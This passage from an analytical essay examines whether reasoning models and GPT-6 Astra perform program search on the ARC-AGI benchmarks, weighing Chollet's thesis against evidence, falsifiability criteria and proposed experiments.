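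R1 is weaker evidence about adapting to new tasks. R1-Zero scored 14%, the same as Claude 3.5, a plain model, and far below o3-preview. Someone who believed that o3 needed an outside search could accept everything DeepSeek reported and still argue that a model without one scores 14%.

That defence became harder to maintain as open models improved. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, checked them by hand and tested eight open-weight reasoning models on them. They ran the models themselves with ordinary sampling, so no hidden algorithm could have been exploring branches. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, drew 63.5% of the test grids correctly. The puzzles are built around simple concepts and are not directly comparable to ARC-AGI-1, and the models had probably seen similar ones in training. Still, a single chain of thought was evidently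 enough to solve many puzzles that did not exist when the model was trained.

Writing a long chain is not enough, since Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger model from the same developer, also ran in reasoning mode on this test and scored only 10.5%. If both models search in the sense of backtracking, something else accounts for the sixfold difference, and better training is the obvious candidate. By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had moved towards this view, writing that the reasoning of leading models "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that it works where training has supplied the relevant knowledge. This is much more modest than Chollet's 2024 claim that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models.

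ARC Prize more boldly interpreted R1-Zero as having created its own domain-specific language (DSL) "in token space". This is a very loose use of the term. In the first section's DSL, `drop` has one exact effect and a computer can apply it to any grid, whereas the effect of a phrase in a chain of thought depends on how the model responds to it on that occasion.

### Whether the chains contain programs

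Backtracking is easy to find in published chains of thought, but a sentence that looks like a correction may not have affected the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Branches* that interpreting a chain requires resampling it, which means cutting it off after a given sentence and letting the model continue many times. Suppose a model working on the invented task writes "that doesn't match the second example". If its continuations reach the right answer 20% of the time from just before that sentence and 70% from just after it, the correction improved the model's chance of success. If the figure is 70% in both cases, the correction made no difference to that chance. Resampling chains on ARC puzzles would be the most direct test of whether reasoning models search within them.

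Another approach is to look at the rules models arrive at. Beger and colleagues asked models to state a rule along with each grid. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid agreed with the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. To that extent, the stated rule behaves like a program that the model then carries out.

Many of the rules were not the intended ones. In one puzzle the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which worked on all the examples. Beger and colleagues treat such rules as a failure of humanlike abstraction. A computer that tries programs until one reproduces the examples would accept Claude's rule too, so an unintended rule that fits every example isn't evidence against program search.

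Rules that contradict the examples are more revealing. In another puzzle, where the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, o3 proposed removing all the smallest ones, which did not fit every example. Any system that ran its candidate programs on the examples would have rejected this rule. Mistakes like this support Chollet's point that chains of thought are not grounded in execution. Giving o3 access to Python did not fix them, since its accuracy on text was slightly lower with Python than without. A model with an interpreter evidently does not always use it to test its rule.

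The rules also vary from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases, its rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) all three times in only about 55% of cases. Each run seems to draw one candidate from a range of possible rules, which would explain why voting over many samples helps.

Mondorf and colleagues found similar inconsistency on a larger scale. They gave each puzzle ten test grids, where most ARC tasks have only one or two. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A Python program that captured the rule would solve all ten every time, but the model has to work out each answer afresh, so small error rates accumulate. If it always found the right rule and applied it correctly to 90% of grids, it would solve all ten for only 35% of puzzles. If it instead had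 a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would solve all ten for about 1%. The actual 23% suggests that the model has a fairly reliable grasp of some rules and only a partial grasp of many others.

They also examined the model's internal activity after it had read the three example pairs but before it wrote any reasoning. They checked whether the activity for one puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same type of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, or to that for a puzzle with a different type. In the early layers the model grouped puzzles mainly by layout, but at layer 39 the puzzle with the same type of operation was closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 71.6%.

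Patel had suggested something like this in June 2024, when he asked Chollet why the early layers of a language model could not represent the input while the middle layers combined stored circuits into a program. Chollet replied, "Possibly. Why not?", but said that such a model ought to be able to solve ARC. The new measurements show that the model has some information about the type of operation before its chain of thought begins. They do not show any search, and Mondorf and colleagues stress that they have not established that the model uses this information. If it does, the network serves as the intuition in Chollet's hybrid. It would suggest that the invented task involves falling cells, and the model would then have to work out the rest in its chain of thought.

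The evidence supports a weaker version of Chollet's reading. Reasoning models propose rules in words, often test them and sometimes replace them, which is a kind of program search within a single chain of thought. There is no direct evidence for the outside, evaluator-guided search that he thought most likely, and later models have shown that it is unnecessary.

### Astra's symbolic notes

The argument resumed in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. Astra kept notes in a compressed notation as it played, and ARC Prize published several from the game s5i5. One reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. Others record the position of a rotating hub or list the screen coordinates of each control. In a different game, Astra logged the turn number and its character's position, direction and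 carried items.

ARC Prize calls this an improvised algebraic shorthand and says it falls short of a full programming language. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Like `turn`, `drop`, the plan for s5i5 names a few operations and puts them in order. But Astra had to discover these operations by playing, whereas the designer of a DSL supplies them in advance. The game also gave Astra the grounding that Chollet had found missing in o3, since a wrong rule soon led to a move that did not have the predicted effect.

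Astra went further when it could run code. In a test with a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For the maze game tu93, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is program search in a strict sense, with a neural network writing programs and a computer executing them. But the headline score came from a different test, and the search took place in software Astra had written, which does not tell us how Astra came up with that software.

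Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent nearly a decade campaigning for AI systems with symbolic models of the world. The same day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates such models. He labelled his assessment very tentative, said that little was known about how the system worked, and considered the key question to be how robust the ability was.

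A trained network producing symbols is what Patel's optimistic friends expected. They never denied that a capable model would need to plan and keep track of rules, but they thought it would learn to do so through more training. The dispute was largely about whether engineers would have to supply the symbolic machinery or a network could learn it. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that anyone built a symbolic component into Astra, so on the public evidence, Astra learned it. Marcus has a better case in the PRO-LONG test, where the system included a separate symbolic part, the computer that ran Astra's code.

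How much the notes contributed is also unclear. Astra did much worse when it kept only its notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning, which suggests that the notes did not contain its whole model of a game. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it is symbolic like the notes.

A tester could check whether Astra's notes guide its play by changing one symbol in them, such as the one recording the hub's orientation, and seeing whether its next moves follow the altered note. Making Astra write its notes in ordinary prose of the same length would show whether the compact notation gives it an advantage.

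### Whether System 2 was hard to add

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that the System 2 architecture was "the very hard and unobvious part" of building intelligence, and that scaling up memory was easy. When Patel said some people considered the missing ability a fairly simple addition, Chollet answered, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

The claim that the solution was unobvious **failed**. The solution was reinforcement learning on successful reasoning traces, which Patel had just described to Chollet. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had published a model it trained in almost exactly this way.

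"Very hard" is too vague to score, because Chollet gave no measure of difficulty. DeepSeek followed OpenAI quickly, which suggests that the method was not hard to copy, but copying is easier than inventing, and outsiders do not know how many years or failed attempts o1 required. Chollet's remarks about Jack Cole count against his prediction. If test-time training was already a form of program synthesis, then by June 2024 a small team had added the supposedly missing ability to a model with only 240 million parameters.

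Chollet also claimed, more definitely, that to get beyond local generalization "you have to move to a different type of model". He thought o3 confirmed this, writing in December that its improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". McAleese's description of o1 and o3 as language models with more reinforcement learning contradicts him. R1-Zero does too, at least about the network, because DeepSeek changed the training but kept V3's architecture.

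The best defence of Chollet is that a network writing a long chain of thought is a different kind of system from the same network answering at once. As davidad remarked, the chain serves as a tape, like the one in Alan Turing's theoretical computer. The model can store intermediate results on it, return to them and continue for as many steps as a problem needs, which changes what the system can compute. But Chollet had expected the outer structure to be a discrete program search. On the available evidence, the claim that a different type of model was necessary **failed** too, since the outer structure of the reasoning models that outsiders can inspect is still a language model predicting one token after another.

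## Whether the thesis can still be proved wrong

Chollet classified o3 as a program searcher, which turned a result that had contradicted his forecast into support for his theory. Patel had made a similar complaint about his treatment of language models in June 2024: "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation." Chollet replied that interpolation can't handle every kind of novelty, because if it could, language models would already be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Taken literally, that reply would let him discount any success short of AGI.

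Whether evidence can count against the thesis depends on which version of it someone holds:

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No network trained by gradient descent adapts to real novelty unless someone adds a discrete search component | Such a network, with no search program or code interpreter around it, solves tasks that meet an agreed test of novelty |
| Middle | Plain inference cannot adapt to real novelty | A model that gives only its answer, with no written reasoning and no learning at test time, solves new tasks about as often as people do |
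| Weak | Whatever adapts to real novelty is doing program search | A system adapts without searching, on a definition of search chosen before the test |

### The strong and middle versions

The strong version of the thesis has the most evidence against it. Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024 without searching for discrete programs. Later, an open reasoning model using ordinary sampling got 63.5% of the grids right on newly written puzzles.

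Two very small networks add to the case. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network trained on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles but not on their test answers, and it solved 44% of the public tasks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% on the same tasks for a network with 75 million parameters. Cognizant set out to train a fitness function, which scores candidate grids so that an evolutionary search can improve them. The search results were disappointing, but the network built to supply candidates solved the tasks well. It still ranks several candidate grids before answering, which is search in a very loose sense, but the candidates are not programs. Both results were reported by the developers themselves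 and are on public tasks.

A defender of the strong version can say that none of these puzzles was really new. Vakde states that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need, so a solver meets new rules made of familiar concepts. Patel had pointed out more generally that models have seen so much that people struggle to tell whether an example lies outside their training data. The two sides would therefore first have to agree on a test of novelty. In June 2024 Chollet said that each ARC puzzle was novel, and by that standard the strong version is false. He soon stopped holding it. In ARC Prize's o3 announcement, he listed test-time training and search in latent space (a network's internal numerical representations) as other viable ways to recombine knowledge.

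The middle version has held up better. It needs a threshold, because the best plain baseline of 2024 scored 14% rather than zero. A reasonable threshold might be solving half of a set of new puzzles that average people solve 60% of the time.

The middle version also needs a definition of plain inference. Chollet complained in June 2024 that language models mostly did "static inference", in which the model is frozen and learns nothing while in use. But a reasoning model's weights are frozen too. If plain inference means any use of a frozen model, o3 refuted the middle version in December 2024. If it means answering with no written reasoning and no learning at test time, the scores of plain models up to 2024 support the middle version.

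### What would count as search

Only a system that adapts without searching would refute the weak version. Chollet uses "search" so broadly, to include test-time training and chains of thought in English, that such a system is almost impossible to find. He even granted Patel that the middle layers of a network might search for programs while it answers. If that counted too, even a plain model's success would not refute the weak version, because any success would be attributed to some form of search and any failure to the lack of it.

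Agreeing beforehand on a definition of search would make the thesis testable. For example, a system might count as searching only if it proposes at least two different rules for a task, checks them against the examples, and uses the result to choose between them. Greenblatt's program-writing system would qualify, as would a reasoning model that tries mirroring the grid, sees that this doesn't fit, and tries rotating it. The ARChitects' 2024 system would not qualify, because it compares candidate grids and never proposes a rule. Under this definition, that system's score of 53.5% on ARC's private tasks would refute the weak version of the thesis if those tasks count as novel.

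If the definition of search were widened to include any computation that adapts a system to its task at test time, the ARChitects' system would qualify. But the weak version would then be the same as the middle version, that a system has to adapt at test time. If the definition also covered whatever happens inside a network as it produces a direct answer, the weak version would rule out nothing. A more modest claim, that the most capable systems usually search, could still be true under the narrow definition.

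The word "memorization" also makes the thesis harder to test. Patel brought up grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, begins to get new ones right. Chollet called this memorization plus regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions). "A.k.a. generalization?" Patel asked, and Chollet agreed that it led to generalization. Patel also objected that nobody would say a child who could solve any algebra problem had memorized algebra. Chollet used the word consistently, saying that people who learn addition memorize a program too. But if memorized programs can generalize, calling a model's ability memorization isn't enough to predict which new cases the model will fail on.

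### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning it must rule out something people could observe. He contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity, which would have been hard to defend if starlight had not bent near the Sun, with the psychological theories of Freud and Adler. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Each psychologist's theory could explain both men equally well, so neither man's behaviour could test it.

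By Popper's standard, Chollet's claim about the Caesar cipher was a very good prediction because it gave a specific number at which models would fail. The strong and middle versions of the thesis are also falsifiable once people agree on what counts as novel. The weak version leaves search undefined, so no result could prove it wrong, which was Popper's objection to the psychologists' theories.

Popper's test is hard to apply to a single failed prediction because scientists can often blame another assumption, sometimes correctly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, therefore judged theories by how they changed over time. He called a series of revisions progressive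 if they predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if they only accounted for known facts.

Chollet's account of o3 implied some new facts, and the evidence for them is mixed. No direct evidence has appeared that an evaluator guides the search, and R1-Zero worked without human-written chains of thought. The mistaken rules that o3 produced give some support to his point that chains of thought can go wrong because nothing executes them.

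Chollet's account of ARC-AGI-2 did better. He told Fast Company he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for that benchmark, using the public puzzles to generate more (quoted by funkervogt in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*). He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. If he was right, a model prepared this way should do badly when the format changes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, got only 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. (ARC Prize's revised scoring later made this 0.50%.) The drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because ARC-AGI-3's games also required exploration and the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning between turns.

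Chollet expected developers to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, though he thought it would be harder and more expensive. He also told Fast Company, as Semafor reported, that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The two statements are compatible if he thought brute forcing was too difficult to produce rapid gains. But a rapid rise could mean either that models had learned to adapt or that laboratories had spent more than he expected, and the score alone would not show which.

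Counting test-time training as program synthesis is, by Lakatos's standard, the least successful revision of the thesis. It redescribed a method that already worked and led to no new predictions about it.

### A worked example with probabilities

Probability theory shows more exactly why a theory has to make risky predictions. Suppose a tester is about to give a model some new puzzles, and success means solving more than 80% of them. We can compare each of three theories with an agnostic who has no theory and gives success a 50% chance. In each comparison, an observer starts with 50% confidence in the theory and 50% in the agnostic. The numbers are invented.

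Bayes' rule says how the observer should update. If a sceptical theory gives success a 10% chance, it gives failure a 90% chance, and a failure raises the observer's confidence in it to:

```
(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 64%
```

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Theory | Chance it gives to success | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
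| Sceptical | 10% | 17% | 64% |
| Optimistic | 90% | 64% | 17% |
| Compatible with either result | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The sceptical and optimistic theories each gain when they are right and lose more when they are wrong. The theory that is compatible with either result stays at 50%. It can still gain on a bolder rival that predicts wrongly. If it were compared with the optimistic theory instead of the agnostic, a failure would raise it from 50% to 83%. But the agnostic would gain just as much, so the theory would deserve no credit for its content.

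Defining search in advance would allow evidence to count against the weak version. Suppose the weak version implies a 90% chance that a successful system will turn out to search, while a rival theory implies 40%. If testers examine a successful system and find search, confidence in the weak version rises from 50% to 69%. If they find none, it falls to 14%.

### The conditions Chollet set himself

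In June 2024, Patel asked what GPT-5 would have to do to convince Chollet that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet wanted a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He said he would apply the same standard to any other AI technique. Patel later asked whether a model scoring 80% on ARC within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said. He added that he would like the model to have trained only on core knowledge, but then allowed any information not explicitly meant to anticipate the test set.

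o3 passed 80% six months later. Whether it met the training condition is arguable, since OpenAI had trained it on 300 public ARC tasks. Chollet mostly behaved as though the condition had been met, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also said that o3 was not AGI, which is consistent with his earlier answer, since being on track for AGI is different from having reached it. But he credited the result to search and not to language models as such, so it changed his view of their limits less than Patel's question had suggested it might.

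The other condition is too vague to score because Chollet never said how many cases make a critical mass. Astra has since learned dozens of hidden games. That seems to be enough, unless OpenAI trained it on very similar games.

In December 2024 Chollet said that AGI would be here once nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single such task would show that AGI was not here yet, but no number of failed attempts could prove that such a task was impossible. A time limit would make the criterion usable. For example, a team of designers could have six months and a fixed budget to write 100 tasks that most people solve and the best model mostly fails.

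The gap is closing by this criterion. It took about five years for a model to score 80% on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on the Provider Adapter harness.

In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Whether Astra is as efficient as a human depends on which kind of efficiency counts. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person who finished a level, but it cost about 25 times what ARC Prize paid people per game, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity on one game, and Astra's $315 is roughly 470,000 times as much. This comparison is unfair to Astra because it compares a retail price with the cost of raw energy, but ARC Prize does not specify in its definition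 which comparison to use.

### The charge of moving goalposts

After Astra's release, intenex argued that a model must effectively be AGI if it nearly completes the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's designers have repeatedly made it harder. In the same discussion, a commenter called refulgentis was sure that a fourth version of the test would follow, and joked that everyone could avoid calling it "moving the goalposts".

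Another commenter, ACCount37, replied that ARC had never been a test of whether AGI had arrived. It was meant to find tasks that people did well and current AI did badly, so that developers would work on them. The record supports this. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times that year. ARC Prize says it also made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Case and Danger compare the original ARC to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which beginners in machine vision train their first models. They think ARC was designed to detect the bare minimum of general fluid intelligence.

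ARC Prize's publicity has probably encouraged the misunderstanding. According to Semafor, the foundation said ARC-AGI-3 would serve as a warning when true AGI arrived. When Astra nearly completed the test less than six months later, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Someone who had read only the first statement could reasonably think the standard had changed.

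Others accused ARC Prize of making high scores too hard to reach from the start. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that a critic called scaling01 thought the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 was designed to produce low scores. Chollet answered that models did well only when people built elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the human intelligence was in the scaffolding. Astra's result on the Standard harness counts against both claims, because it scored 62.7% without any scaffolding made for the games.

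ARC Prize was entitled to replace a benchmark once models had nearly completed it, and it had said beforehand that a high score would not prove AGI. The charge of changing standards after the fact is stronger against the program-search thesis, because Chollet called o3's method program search only after the model had succeeded, and he had little information about how it worked.

### His forecasts since 2024

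Chollet has changed his mind about the speed of progress more than about its cause. He had long held that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. In an August 2024 keynote, summarized in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that language models' apparent improvements in some of their weak areas came only from superficial, brittle fixes.

After o3, Chollet wrote of a "genuine breakthrough" and advised people to plan for AI that could compete with human work on such tasks "within a fairly short timeline". In a later talk, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he still argued that simply making models bigger had run its course. He expected the field to move towards systems that develop their own solutions to new problems, much as programmers do.

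When Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in about half the time he had expected, he predicted that the speed of progress would "surprise a lot of people", according to a post quoted in the discussion with intenex. He added that the new models would challenge opinions people had formed using older ones.

None of these statements gives a year for AGI, so they are too vague to score as forecasts of when it will arrive. His belief that progress requires new ideas is also hard to test. ACCount37 dismissed it, saying that a bigger model with more computing at test time usually beats ARC benchmarks. But reinforcement learning on chains of thought can be described as a new idea or as another thing to scale up, so the two could agree on every fact about o3 and still disagree about which description is right.

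### What is known about ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize has published very little about its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4. Case and Danger wrote in 2026 that the benchmark had no official release material, and described its subject as open-ended innovation. In September ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design or helps build its successor. It has not announced a format or scoring method for either.

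The change is understandable because, as ARC Prize concedes, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. But a test of recursive self-improvement would not fit Chollet's criterion of December 2024, because designing AI systems is not easy for ordinary people.

Open-ended innovation fits the criterion better, since ordinary people do invent things. But it is harder to score than an ARC grid, which is either right or wrong, because judges can disagree about whether an invention is new or useful. To keep the comparison with people, ARC Prize would need to give people and AI systems the same problems and have judges rate the results without knowing who or what produced them.

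### Tests that would separate the views

Developers can brute force a test in advance only if they can guess roughly what the tasks will look like, so one useful test would keep the format secret. Designers could write several kinds of task that involve neither grids nor games, such as tasks with rules for transforming strings of invented symbols or wiring up small imaginary machines. Before the test, they would publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short code that lets anyone check later that the tasks haven't changed. Each model would attempt the tasks once, with its weights fixed before the format became public, and a group of ordinary people would attempt them too.

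If models succeeded on ARC mainly through practice on similar tasks, their scores should fall steeply while people do well. If they learned to adapt more generally, they should keep most of their advantage. Several formats are necessary because a model might fail at one simply by misreading it. Running each model with and without written reasoning would also test the middle version.

A different experiment would measure what explicit search adds. Testers would take one model and give it the same amount of computing per task in each of three conditions:

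- **One chain:** the model reasons at length and answers once.
- **Voting:** it makes many independent attempts, and the most common answer wins.
- **Program search:** it writes Python programs, and a computer runs them on the examples and returns the errors.

The computing budget has to include running the programs. The testers would then repeat the comparison at ten and a hundred times the budget, on tasks that independent judges had sorted by novelty. The strong version of the thesis implies that only program search will solve the most novel tasks, however much computing the other conditions get. If the other conditions solve them too, search isn't necessary, though it may still need less computing or be more reliable.

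Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would also be worthwhile, because techniques tend to move from the software into the network. In its report on the launch of ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique before developers built it into models, and that ARC Prize expects the same to happen with the best ideas from harnesses. If networks gain the benefits of program search through training, the gap between the conditions should shrink with each generation.

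The remaining question is whether a model uses the rule it writes down. In the invented task from the first section, a model might write that the grid turns clockwise and the cells then fall, which makes the bottom row of the test answer 8 1 4. A tester could stop the model after that sentence, change "clockwise" to "anticlockwise" and let it continue. If the model then draws 4 1 8, it is following the written rule as a program. If it still draws 8 1 4 and hasn't written a correction, the answer came from something other than the text. To test for search as well, the tester would let the model propose only one rule per chain, with no revisions. On tasks where the model normally tries several rules, its accuracy should fall sharply if the search matters, and hardly change if the rejected rules didn't affect its answers.
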